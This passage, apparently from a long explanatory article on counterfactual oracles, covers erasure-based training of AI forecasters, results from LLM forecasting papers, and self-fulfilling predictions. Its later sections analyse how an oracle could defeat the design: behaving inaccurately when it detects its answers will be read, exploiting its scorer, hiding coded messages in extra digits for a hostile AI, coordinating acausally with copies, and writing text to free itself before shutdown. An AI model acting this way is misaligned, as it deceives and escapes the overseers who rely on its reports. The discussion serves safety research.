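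The method also removes the reward for influence, even under reinforcement learning, because the outcome was fixed before the model answered. The reaction function is therefore flat, and the second term of the slope disappears. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the usual training method, has the model attempt a question several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

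In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then on another 100,000 generated automatically. Their Brier scores are squared errors, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model scored 0.215. The best trained version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

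They also found that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest probabilities if the training method distorts it. Standard GRPO divides the scores for each question by their standard deviation. A model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts within ten points of 0% or 100%. When they left out the division, the figure fell to 7.9%.

Ye and colleagues explain the distortion. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k, and σ_k the spread in the scores of the model's attempts if k happens. With large groups, and ignoring a small constant in the division, training moves the model towards probabilities proportional to

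q_k / σ_k

instead of q_k. Take the bank with a 20% chance of a run, and suppose the model's attempts cluster closely around 20%. Their Brier scores vary four times as much if the run happens as if it doesn't. The run therefore gets a quarter of its proper weight, and the target drops from 20% to 5.9%. As the attempts move down, the imbalance grows and the target drops further. An oracle trained on erased answers would have the same problem unless its developer also left out the division.

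According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), extreme forecasts are also likely a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

Later projects made large gains with modest amounts of data. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions and improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model about seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. Ye and colleagues improved their model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score for questions with several outcomes. Assigning equal probabilities to the outcomes gives 0.771 on that version.

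*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes a similar project by the forecasting company Mantic. Training on about 10,000 questions raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. That put it slightly ahead of the best general models in the test. The model had Mantic's forecasting tools and received research gathered in advance. Without them, training raised the score by only 3 points.

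### Leaks from the future

The answer to a settled question already exists, and it can leak to the model. Chandak and colleagues use fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of online search engines, because publishers update old articles and later events affect search rankings. The questions themselves also leaked answers, and training on them without removing the leaks made the model a worse forecaster. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the same work, also reports that performance drops if the model trains directly on the uncurated questions.

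Repeating questions during training can also leak information about the future. Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed the model each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have been trained on outcomes from after the question's date.

Strict filters can also keep out evidence a model needs. Afifi and colleagues let their model search the web during training, but restrict it with a list of blocked sites, a date filter, and a second language model that checks each result. In one example, the trained model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The filters rejected two pages the model tried to open, and one search returned only an article from August 2024. The model answered 20%, and the question resolved as no, but its evidence was badly outdated.

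Erasure avoids this whole problem. When the oracle seals its answer on Monday, there is no record of Friday's events for it to find.

### How the forecasters compare with people

Afifi and colleagues report that their model, trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, scored better than every frontier model they tested. Its Brier score on 265 later questions was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That is close to a tie, and neither score is impressive, because answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250, which is better than both. The test was hard by design. It left out questions that traders were already confident about, and the models weren't given the market price, which itself scored 0.189. When the models were given the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat it.

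Tournament results are more favorable to AI. Mantic reports that its system, which used general models without special training, beat both the community forecast and most of the professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup. The company is reporting on its own product, but the questions were still open when the systems answered them, so leaked answers can't explain the result.

On this evidence, the best AI forecasters compete with skilled people but don't reliably beat a liquid market. The comparisons leave out the strongest models released since, so they may understate what AI can now do. The projects' scores can't be ranked because each project used its own questions.

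### What settled questions can't replace

The table shows how many questions a counterfactual oracle would have to answer to get the same number of scored questions or events at a 1% erasure rate.

| Project | Settled questions or events used for training | Questions needed at 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | about 103,000 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | about 211,000 |
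| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 | 512,000 |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000, then 100,000 more | 1 million, then 10 million more |
| Chandak and colleagues | about 52,000 | about 5.2 million |

With a saving this large, any sensible developer would start with settled questions. Their outcomes are also the right kind, since they occurred without anyone reading the new model's forecasts. However, people had read other forecasts, possibly including some from earlier models.

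However, using settled questions loses the guarantee that the random draw provides. A settled question has an older date and comes with filtered evidence, so a capable model could learn to tell it from a live one. Good answers to settled questions would then not show how the model treats live ones. A developer can make the two harder to tell apart by presenting live questions in the same format, but the news in them will still be more recent than anything in the training set. This is probably a minor worry for current forecasting models. It matters more for the very capable oracle that the design assumes, which might recognize when people will read its answer.

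Settled questions also cover only what people chose to do. The record covers the treatments that doctors tested but contains little about those they rejected. A hospital using erasure, however, could commit to testing some of the rejected treatments.

Chandak and colleagues point out that any fixed training set also loses value as developers adopt newer models whose training data already include the answers. Replacing it means using more recent events, some of which may have happened after people read the deployed model's forecasts. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that they trained only on past events and didn't evaluate feedback loops after deployment.

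FutureWorld comes closer to real erasure. At eight each evening, the model answers questions about the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The system stores the answers, looks up the outcomes the following evening, and updates the model. Han and colleagues report that three open models improved over successive rounds. If the operators also kept every answer sealed until its event was over, this would be a counterfactual oracle with an erasure rate of 100%. To let people read some of the answers, the operators would have to choose at random which ones to seal, and readers could ask only about the next day.

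A developer could combine the methods by training on settled questions and using a small erasure rate mainly to check the result. The check would still require many live questions. With 1,265 test questions, the 2025 paper estimated its best model's average score only to within about 0.0125. At 1% erasure, a check that precise would take about 126,500 live questions, or more than eight months at 500 a day.

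## What the answer is worth once someone reads it

Collecting more erased answers only teaches the oracle what happens when nobody reads its forecast. Its users do read the forecast, and that can change the outcome. In the bank example, the oracle reports a 20% chance of a run. When the newspaper prints that figure, depositors calm down a little and the chance falls to 15.8%, so the printed forecast is 4.2 percentage points too high.

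The forecast still influences the bank and could harm it by accident, but the design stops the oracle from choosing a forecast for its influence. The oracle would have reported 20% whether depositors were going to panic at the figure or open new accounts.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a forum post that offered prize money for good questions to put to an oracle, warns that the answer might mean nothing real to its readers, because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". How much that matters depends on the question.

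### From rain to flood warnings

For some questions, reading the answer doesn't affect its accuracy. A forecast of rain or an earthquake has a flat reaction function, meaning that the outcome is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. The function is nearly flat for a forecast that few people see or that nobody can act on. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend such questions for their low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a short list of answers and whose users always read its answer.

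Profits and share prices probably shift somewhat when people read a forecast of them. The published number is then wrong, but the decision based on it may still be right. A regulator who steps in only when the chance of a run exceeds 50% does the same thing whether that chance is 20% or 15.8%.

A ranking can stay the same even when publishing the answer shifts the outcomes a lot. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. In their example with 26 companies, publication raises every profit by the same proportion, so the most profitable company stays the most profitable. At the other extreme, naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. If people always read an oracle's answers to questions like that, the oracle mostly determines the outcome instead of describing it.

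Warnings can produce very large gaps between the prediction and the outcome, because people issue them to change what happens. In the biblical story, Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed was a good warning even though it turned out wrong, because the people repented and the city survived.

Suppose a river town asks for a forecast of whether its levee will fail this spring. The chance of failure is 30% if nobody reads the forecast. The higher the forecast, the more the town spends on repairs. If the town reads a forecast of p, the chance falls to 30% − 2.7p. Once p reaches 10%, the town makes the full repair and the chance stays at 3%.

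The counterfactual oracle reports a 30% chance of failure, the town makes the full repair, and the chance drops to 3%. The only self-confirming forecast is about 8.1%, which prompts a partial repair that leaves the chance at 8.1%. Failure is nearly three times as likely after this accurate forecast as after the counterfactual one, which was 27 points above the actual chance.

The town also needs the 30% to decide whether the repair is worth its cost. If a failure would do $100 million of damage, a full repair that costs $5 million and cuts the risk from 30% to 3% prevents an expected $27 million of damage. A forecast of 3% would be correct after the repair, but the council couldn't tell from it why the repair was worth paying for.

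Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, reach a similar conclusion about predictions used to decide who receives something. They argue that such predictions should typically estimate a counterfactual outcome. Suppose a school has a few places in a tutoring program. A student who would fail without tutoring and pass with it should be near the top of the list, but an accurate forecast of her eventual result would put her near the bottom.

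### Where the case for warnings fails

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but people in that scenario still carry out the plans they already had. Suppose another town's levee has only a 2% chance of failing because an engineer inspects it every March and fixes whatever she finds. The oracle reports 2%, and the council reads the figure, decides that the levee is safe, and cancels the inspection.

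The 2% was correct for a world in which nobody read the prediction, and it was low because of the precaution that the council then dropped. A high answer shows that existing plans aren't enough, which is usually a good reason to do more, but a low answer doesn't show that those plans were unnecessary. So the argument for relying on these predictions is much stronger when they are alarming than when they are reassuring.

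It also works only for readers who can change the outcome. Once the council in the first town has committed to the full repair, a family choosing flood insurance there needs the 3% figure. If the family relies on the oracle's 30%, it will pay far too much.

Sometimes the danger is people's reaction to the warning. Suppose the chance of a run on the bank were 70% if no one read the oracle's answer. That figure would be useful to a central bank, which could lend the bank money. Printing it in the newspaper would raise the chance to 71.8%, which is a small rise with this reaction function, but it would do some harm and no good. The oracle's answer therefore isn't enough to decide who should see it.

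### Heitzig's objection

Heitzig thinks it is a mistake to ask an oracle about a world where no one reads its answer. He is criticizing a suggestion from recent work on non-agentic AI that people should ask an oracle only counterfactual questions. In the simplest version, they would ask how likely an event is, assuming someone deletes the answer or it has no effect on the world.

He argues that once people have read the answer, the assumption that they never learn it is "plainly false". That assumption never described their situation, because they knew when they asked that they would read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer predicts what would happen in a situation they are not in.

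Heitzig also denies that an oracle's influence is a fault for designers to remove, since people consult an oracle to be informed and therefore influenced. He thinks it should predict what will happen after someone reads its answer. Several answers may then be correct, and he would handle that problem separately.

Part of this doesn't fit a counterfactual oracle. If a random device erases 1% of answers, people don't know when they ask whether they will get to read the answer, and the assumption that no one will read it is true for the erased 1%. But the main point stands, because the assumption is false for everyone who receives an answer, and those are the people who use it.

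Its implications are less clear. The town with the weak levee also acted on a forecast whose assumption was false, and it was right to. Any decision compares at least two futures, of which at most one will happen. A patient who asks how her illness would progress without treatment still cares about the answer after she starts treatment. The council asked for the forecast to find out whether it should change the town's future, so the 30% figure was useful even though Heitzig is right that it doesn't describe what will actually happen.

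His own example suits the objection better. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. In his numerical version, the chance is 40% if the oracle declines to answer, but his formula puts it at about 31% once the oracle announces 40%. If the founder wants to know her actual chance, perhaps because she is deciding whether to take another job, the oracle's answer is about nine points too high. She can't see the error unless she knows how she and her investors will react.

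### Readers who correct the forecast

A reader who knows how depositors react to the forecast can correct for it. Suppose an investor abroad holds the bank's bonds but has no account there. She sees the printed 20%, applies the reaction function, and concludes that the chance of a run is 15.8%. She needs to correct only once, because the function already includes everything depositors do after reading the paper.

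This changes if she publishes her figure and depositors treat it as the new forecast. Repeated corrections then work like rounds of retraining and lower the forecast from 15.8% to the self-confirming 10%. Heitzig proves more generally that if the reaction is continuous and a higher forecast never lowers the true probability, a person who starts from the no-forecast baseline and keeps correcting will approach a self-confirming answer. He uses this result to build his own alternative, an oracle that reports a range.

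Public correction therefore leads back to a self-confirming answer, which erasure was meant to avoid. But an ordinary oracle could choose among the self-confirming answers to improve its score. Here, the predicted 20% chance if the answer goes unread determines which one readers reach, and the counterfactual oracle had no reason to skew that figure.

The protection is weak near the unstable point at 60%. An accidental two-point error in the oracle's forecast could determine whether repeated correction ends at 10% or at 90%. Near that point, it would be better for everyone to stop publishing corrections.

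All of this requires the reaction function, which readers rarely have. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor trained to answer what would happen if its published output were set to a given value. Its training data could include toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes. If the training worked, someone could ask the predictor what would happen after an announcement of 20% and get an answer of 15.8%.

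A counterfactual oracle could supply the same information, with some drawbacks. The newspaper would commit to printing a preset forecast of 20% whenever an erasure occurs, and ask the oracle how likely a run would then be. The oracle's hidden answer couldn't affect what happened that week, so it would score best by reporting 15.8%. But the newspaper would have to present the preset figure as a real forecast, since depositors might react differently to a number they knew was a test. It would also need a separate experiment for each figure it wanted to test, and few newspapers would print false forecasts about a real bank.

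### How far do forecasts move people?

None of the reaction functions above comes from data. The closest recent evidence is in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, which reports four online studies with 1,305 participants. The studies are based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted.

Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The participant knows these rules but not the prediction, and knows that the contents of Box B are already fixed. Taking both boxes therefore always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. Participants who take only Box B (called one-boxing) presumably do so because their choice seems connected to what the AI predicted.

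In the comparison groups, a random device filled Box B instead. The third study replaced the boxes with three written scenarios, including a job interview, that had the same structure, and compared them with versions without a prediction.

| Study | One-boxing without an AI prediction | One-boxing with an AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second study, no contact with the AI | 15.3% | 45.0% |
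| Second study, after a short chat with the AI | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Third study, written scenarios | 10.6% | 26.7% |

The AI made no real predictions, and the researchers told participants nothing about its accuracy, but participants in the second study still estimated its accuracy at about 62%. The effect also occurs with human experts. In the written scenarios, a human expert's prediction raised the figure to 36.6%.

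The fourth study was the repeated game in which people drifted towards the AI's prediction. It had five rounds, and participants saw the prediction and the result after each one. When the AI always predicted two boxes, one-boxing was still 30.6% in the last round, twice the 15.3% in the second study's random condition. The researchers describe the effect as persisting after five failed predictions. This slightly overstates it, because participants had seen at most four results when they made their fifth choice, and the prediction had failed only in the rounds where they took one box. Although the comparison is between two separate studies, people who had seen the AI get them wrong didn't simply start ignoring it.

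In the first three studies, people chose without seeing the prediction, but believing that one existed still shifted their behavior by 15 to 30 percentage points. Erasure hides what the oracle predicted, but depositors may still know that the newspaper's oracle has made a forecast about their bank. A world where nobody reads the forecast may therefore differ from a world with no oracle.

The oracle still has no incentive to steer, since this effect is the same whatever the sealed forecast contains. But the effect does change what the 20% means. To learn how the bank would fare without any oracle, the newspaper would have to keep the question secret as well as the answer.

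The shift would probably be smaller among bank depositors. The game tied each participant's payment to a prediction about that participant, which gave people an unusually strong reason to care about a forecast they couldn't see. A depositor has much less reason to care about a sealed forecast.

There is less evidence from everyday use. *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2026) is a study of menstrual-cycle apps in which the researchers also used such an app themselves. Three of them developed symptoms after the app predicted them. One repeatedly had headaches soon after reading that she would, or later the same day. She began to wonder whether the app knew her body better than she did.

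Nobody could work out with this method how much the predictions had contributed to the headaches. The app may simply have been right. To find out, it could hide its prediction on randomly chosen days and ask about headaches every day. This would be a medical trial that uses the simplest form of erasure.

In financial markets, a forecast could push the price first one way and then the other. Suppose an investor with Warren Buffett's following buys shares in a company at $30, and imitators push the price to $33. His judgment looks correct even though the company has not yet earned any more. If its profits then disappoint, the price falls back.

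A pessimistic forecast can make itself wrong. Suppose the same investor avoids private equity (funds that buy stakes in companies outside the stock market) because he expects poor returns, and others follow him and withdraw their money. With less to invest, the funds keep only their best prospects, and their average return rises. He would look like a bad forecaster, although returns might well have been poor if nobody had listened to him.

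Both stories are untested reasoning about how investors might respond, and the effect would be hard to isolate because so many other things affect returns. If they are right, a reader can't correct a forecast for a world where nobody reads it with one standard adjustment, because the direction of the error depends on how long people have had to react. The stories also suggest that a famous forecaster's public record is poor evidence of skill. A record of sealed forecasts would be much better evidence, and a counterfactual oracle produces one as it runs.

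### Asking for work that people would have done

Armstrong ran a contest to find questions whose answers stay useful even though the oracle predicts a world where no one reads them. He offered $1,000 in all, including $350 for the best question to ask a counterfactual oracle. Entrants had to state how long each episode would last and how a program would score the answer at the end.

His own example concerns a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder commits in advance that, if the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year, and compare their results. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a rival chosen this way. The question works because the funder can decide what happens after an erasure, and so can ensure that the comparison it needs would take place. For most questions the answer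 isn't erased, and the funder never has to run the comparison.

Many entries used the same trick to get written work. Dai suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI alignment forum during some future period. A program would score the oracle by how closely its text resembled the posts readers ranked highest. He extended the idea to newspapers and scientific journals, under the title "Plagiarize the future". Another entrant would promise to write their past self the most useful message they could, a week after any erasure, and would ask the oracle to predict that message. It could contain lottery numbers or the location of a disaster.

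Other entries proposed using the oracle to predict human judgments. One would have it predict, before a citizens' assembly met, how the members would vote after many weekends of discussion. Its example was the assembly of 99 randomly selected people that Ireland convened to discuss abortion and other issues. In another, a candidate would read a predicted transcript of an upcoming debate, prepare for it, and ask for a new prediction, repeating this until the transcripts consistently showed the candidate winning.

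In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong gave Dai the prize for counterfactual oracles. He wrote that the best suggestions used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work by having it report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

Heitzig's objection mostly doesn't apply to questions of this kind. If a mathematician would have published a proof in November, the proof is just as valid when the oracle supplies it in October. She may now never write it, which would make the forecast false, but the proof's value doesn't depend on the forecast coming true. An ordinary oracle would be a poor choice for the same task, because almost any paper it predicted would count as a correct prediction if its readers then published it.

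Apart from the danger that a long text could carry someone else's influence, the approach has other limits. An oracle that imitates future human work saves time, but it won't go beyond what people would have managed in the period. Also, if researchers were equally likely to write either of two very different posts, the oracle might get its best expected similarity score by predicting a blend of both that nobody would have written.

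Someone must also be able to answer the question when the oracle's answer is erased. Hubinger proposed that a person should then answer it, using the oracle's answers to smaller questions, and that a program should compare the result with the oracle's hidden answer. Dai worried that the oracle might choose its smaller answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Rewarding the oracle only when all the smaller answers are erased too would remove that incentive, but the person would then have to answer everything without help, and the number of smaller questions grows exponentially. Armstrong awarded the idea $50 as one of the interesting entries that didn't quite work.

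Dai's plan to read tomorrow's newspapers would miss some of the disasters where warnings matter most. If a disaster destroyed the oracle or the machinery that scores it, the prediction would never be scored. Ignoring such futures therefore wouldn't hurt the oracle's score, and its predicted newspapers would describe only futures in which the scoring system survives. Dai pointed out that this could give readers a false sense of security. For example, the oracle might warn a town about its levee but not about a war that would destroy the data center.

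## How influence can return despite erasure

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by steering outcomes as long as the ones used to score it don't depend on its answers. Erasure is meant to guarantee this, but each draw hides only one oracle's answer, and erasure doesn't control what goals the oracle learned in training. The most ordinary way for the guarantee to fail begins when a newspaper's forecast is erased and its staff seek another one.

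### Asking again after an erasure

If the newspaper consults a second oracle whenever the draw erases the first one's answer, the first oracle's forecast of a bank run falls from 20% to about 15.8%. As Armstrong and O'Rourke put it, the first oracle reports 𝔼[F | E₁], while the newspaper wants 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], where E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second answers. The newspaper wants the expected outcome when nobody reads either answer.

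More back-ups move the forecast towards the self-confirming 10%. If we ignore the small chance of several erasures in a row, two back-ups bring it to 12.9% and three bring it to 11.3%.

A LessWrong post, *what is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle a...*, argues that asking again may do no harm. Its example is a person who will succeed unless an oracle tells them they will fail. If the draw erases both answers, the person succeeds, so the second oracle predicts success. The first oracle is scored only when the person has read the second oracle's prediction or nothing. The person succeeds in both cases, so the first oracle also predicts success.

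The argument works for this example, and in the bank example the back-ups make the forecast calmer. It fails when readers react strongly against the forecast. Suppose the drivers with f(p) = 1 − p have an 80% chance of a jam if they see no forecast. An oracle with no back-up reports 80%, one with a single back-up reports 20%, and one with two reports 80% again. Nobody can interpret the forecast without knowing how many back-ups the traffic service keeps, even though no oracle is steering.

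In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a post introducing Armstrong's work on the design, a reader suggested having the oracle assume that people will ignore all its later answers too. The reply was that every forecast would then describe a very strange world. If the erasure rate is 1% and the newspaper asks three times, all three answers are erased in only one case in a million, and people who had lost three answers in a row might behave oddly. Armstrong would rather lower the erasure rate and forbid asking again.

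That rule is hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), expect operators to want an answer to every question, and so to ask again in different words or in smaller parts. If its forecast of a bank run is erased, the newspaper might ask whether the bank's cash machines will be empty by the weekend. If it prints that answer, the erased forecast is scored against a week in which depositors read nearly the same thing. The operator could block all questions about the bank until Friday, but someone would have to decide which questions are about the bank.

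### Separate organisations, separate draws

A newspaper that follows the rule still can't control a rival's oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where nobody reads its own answer but people still read the other oracle's answer. If either forecast isn't self-confirming, the other oracle will predict how people react to it, and the two forecasts stop changing only at a fixed point.

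The bank example shows how little erasure then achieves. Suppose two newspapers run identical oracles with separate 1% draws, and depositors react in the same way whether they see one forecast or two matching ones. When the draw erases one forecast, depositors almost always read the other. If both oracles report p, each is giving its best answer when

p = 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × f(p).

This has three solutions, at about 10.2%, 61.9% and 87.9%, which are close to the three original fixed points. The oracles can reach them without reasoning about each other, because each one trains on weeks when its own forecast was hidden and its rival's was published, and so learns how depositors react to the rival's forecast. As with ordinary retraining, the starting points determine whether the forecasts end up low or high.

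Frequent erasure helps because the two higher solutions disappear once the rate passes about 3.8%, leaving only a calm one. But with three newspapers, depositors go without a forecast only if all three lose theirs in the same week, so each newspaper would need to erase about 20% of its answers to get the same protection.

A shared draw is a better remedy. If every newspaper uses the same random number to decide whether to publish its forecast, then each scored forecast comes from a week when depositors read none of them, and all the oracles report 20%. The newspapers can do this easily by sealing their answers and then using a random number that a public source announces. Getting everyone to agree is harder, because every organisation would lose answers on a schedule it doesn't control. A single newcomer with its own draw would also bring the problem back. Rubi and Johannes add that no clear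 line separates an oracle from the many other programs that make predictions, so the parties would also have to agree on whom the rule covers.

Asking the oracle about a world where it doesn't exist would not solve this either. People in that world would still want an answer, so they would build another oracle, which would face the same problem. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracle would have to predict a world where no oracle can exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because no real week takes place in such a world. The oracle's answers would also be less useful for some questions. A world without AI systems could still produce good research on AI safety, but it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying the development of advanced AI.

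### Predictable draws and corruptible scorers

If an oracle can detect when people will read its answer, it can be inaccurate in those cases without lowering its score. Sealing the answer before the draw removes only the most obvious clue. For example, staff might prepare the outcome data in advance only for the questions they expect to score. Researchers have found that current language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so a developer shouldn't count on an oracle missing such clues.

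The automatic scorer is a similar weak point, because Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety claim assumes the oracle can't manipulate it. Researchers have caught current models exploiting faults in the programs that grade them. Erasure also makes an attack harder to notice, since nobody reads the answers the scorer receives. The developer could save those answers for an auditor to read once the scores are final, when the auditor's reaction can no longer affect the reward.

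### Texts by a hostile author

Dai's winning contest entry asked the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on a forum. In the discussion under *Contest*, a reader asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate people. The oracle could then pass on manipulative text without having a bad motive itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI would take over the forum during the month in question. An oracle that answers by picking one possible future at random would give its users a text by that AI about 1% of the time, even though its prediction method was working as intended.

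Dai suggested predicting a more secure forum, such as a private one inside a research team. This would make it harder for an outsider to plant a text, but it wouldn't help against an AI that had taken over the team's computers.

In a worse version, which Dai calls reward takeover, the oracle does have an incentive to influence people. Suppose it writes a long text on Monday and the draw erases it. By Friday, a hostile AI controls the scoring program, reads the stored text, and awards full marks if the text would have persuaded people to build that AI sooner. An oracle that foresees this can raise its expected score by writing such a text. Erasure is rare, so people usually read what it writes.

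The hostile AI might not keep its side of the bargain, because nobody in its own world read the text and it gains nothing there by doing so. Dai pointed out that the scheme requires an AI that would pay in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Paying after tails is a pure loss, but people disposed to pay gain $4,950 on average across the two outcomes.

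The hostile AI is in the position of someone who has seen the coin land tails. Some decision theories recommend that that person pay and others don't, and nobody knows which kind a future AI would follow. The oracle doesn't need an unusual decision theory, because it would receive its reward in the ordinary way.

Even an oracle that gives short answers can hide a message in extra digits. If it reports a 20.04% chance of a run instead of 20%, it loses only 0.00000032 points of expected score. A hostile AI that controlled events at the bank could reward the oracle by preventing the run, which would raise its score from an expected 0.68 to 0.92. Sending the message would therefore raise the oracle's expected score if the chance of such an AI by Friday were above about one in 750,000.

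If the newspaper accepts only whole percentages, the smallest possible change is penalized much more, so the chance would have to exceed about one in 1,200. The oracle would also have only 101 possible answers, too few to explain how to build an AI. A long essay could include that explanation, and a program that scores essays by how closely they resemble the real ones overall might barely penalize an extra paragraph.

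Asking only for essays from the near future, before any hostile AI is likely to exist, may not be safe, because several oracles could pass a message back step by step. Suppose that a hostile AI would arise in ten years, and that each oracle predicts one year ahead. An oracle that people consult nine and a half years from now could help to create the AI at that point, half a year early. An oracle that people consult within the year before that new date could bring the AI forward again, and so on towards the present. Such a chain can't create a hostile AI that would never otherwise have existed.

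The participants in *Contest* found a fairly cheap way to break the chain. Whenever the draw erases a prediction about events N days ahead, people stop using oracles for the next N days, and insurance compensates the clients. The erased prediction is then scored in a period when no later oracle can pass a message back. A direct risk remains, because a hostile AI could still arise in that period without an oracle's help. The pause would also have to cover every organisation's oracles, which requires the same kind of agreement as a shared draw.

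Relying on oracles for safety research raises the direct risk. The oracles predict a world in which people don't get the oracles' answers, so safety research there goes more slowly and a hostile AI is more likely to appear.

The participant who raised these problems concluded that oracles with long answers are dangerous and that nobody should use them. Dai thought this went too far, because using one could still be the best option if the risk were low enough. That seems right. A 1% risk per essay would be intolerable for anyone who planned to read hundreds, but the chance that a hostile AI could arise and take over the scoring within a single afternoon is presumably tiny.

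Users can also limit the damage by having a program reduce the oracle's prediction to a yes-or-no answer. Suppose they ask whether a research project has more than a 20% chance of paying off within a month, and a hostile AI controls the result in 1% of possible futures. A yes then means that the chance in the other futures is at least 19.2%, and a no means that it is at most 20.2%. Even if the hostile AI chose the answer, it could at most double the chance of the result it wanted, compared with choosing the answer by coin toss. Each further yes-or-no answer could double that chance again, so twenty answers could increase it up to a millionfold, and for a page of text the limit is too high to be useful.

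Dai lists an even stranger case, in which the oracle comes to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will soon change its training signal, and answers in whatever way they would reward. The hostile author then doesn't need to exist on Earth. Dai also lists a more mundane concern, that an oracle might predict people imperfectly. It could then imitate an author who writes like a human but has different values, even with no hostile AI involved.

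### What an answer implies about other oracles

The calculation for the two newspapers assumed that each oracle takes the other's forecast as given. But if both run the same program, an oracle can infer that the other's forecast will match its own. Rubi and Johannes therefore distinguish between an oracle that reasons only about what its answer causes and an "acausal" oracle, which also considers what its answer implies about similar systems.

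The difference is large in the bank example. Both newspapers start with forecasts of 10.2%, near the calm solution, and one oracle considers switching to a 100% chance of a run. If it assumes the other forecast will stay at 10.2%, it expects the switch to lower its score in an erased week from about 0.82 to −0.80. If it infers that the other oracle will switch too, it expects that depositors will almost certainly read the other's forecast and cause a run, so its expected score rises to about 0.88. Two counterfactual oracles that reason this way would announce the same false certainty as an ordinary oracle that maximizes its score.

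A shared draw removes this advantage too, because depositors would see neither forecast in a scored week. But it can't undo what similar oracles published in the past. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described an oracle that considers writing a message that could free it. If it would write such a message, similar oracles probably already have, and one of them may be free and able to rescue it in the moments before shutdown. Answering this way changes only the oracle's estimate of the past, not the past itself, but that could be enough to make the dangerous answer look better.

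Influence can also return when answers are short. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider two low-bandwidth oracles that each supply half of one answer, with 32 options per half. Each option may be harmless on its own, but the two halves can combine into any of 1,024 messages, some of which might be harmful. They propose checking and scoring the first half before asking for the second, which works only if somebody can check half an answer.

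Training on past events doesn't favor causal reasoning, which is safer, over acausal reasoning. The outcomes in the data are already fixed, so causal and acausal oracles give the same answers and receive the same scores. Rubi and Johannes hope that oracles reason causally by default, but the safest oracle would ignore both the effects of its answer and what the answer implies. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

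One option is to build an oracle that doesn't know it exists. Developers would need to find and remove the model's knowledge of itself, or remove every hint of its existence from the training data. Rubi and Johannes doubt that this would be reliable, since a model might work out its own existence from as little as the fact that machines can make predictions.

The acausal scenario requires an oracle to be confident that others will reason as it does. That may be far-fetched for models from different companies, but it is less far-fetched for copies of one model, and a company might run thousands of them.

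### Caring only about the current question

Even a single oracle can have a reason to influence events if its goal includes its scores on later questions. Suppose the newspaper plans to ask ten more questions about the bank, each with an expected score of 0.68. A run this week would settle all ten and raise each score to 1. If depositors read a forecast that a panic is certain, the chance of a run rises from 15.8% to 94.6%. With a 1% erasure rate, making this false forecast adds about 2.5 points to the expected total for the later questions if they are scored. The forecast loses 1.28 points if it is scored itself. Each forecast has the same 1% chance of being scored, so the expected gain from announcing a panic is still larger than the expected loss.

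Rubi and Johannes note that two natural objectives that include future predictions cause different problems. An oracle that maximizes its total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes its total error benefits if people stop asking questions. Both objectives give the oracle a reason to use its published answers to change what people do.

Acausal reasoning can bring the problem back even for an oracle that cares about only one question. The oracle might accept a slightly worse answer now because that choice implies that earlier oracles made similar sacrifices, including some that made its own question easier. Caring only about the current question is therefore probably necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

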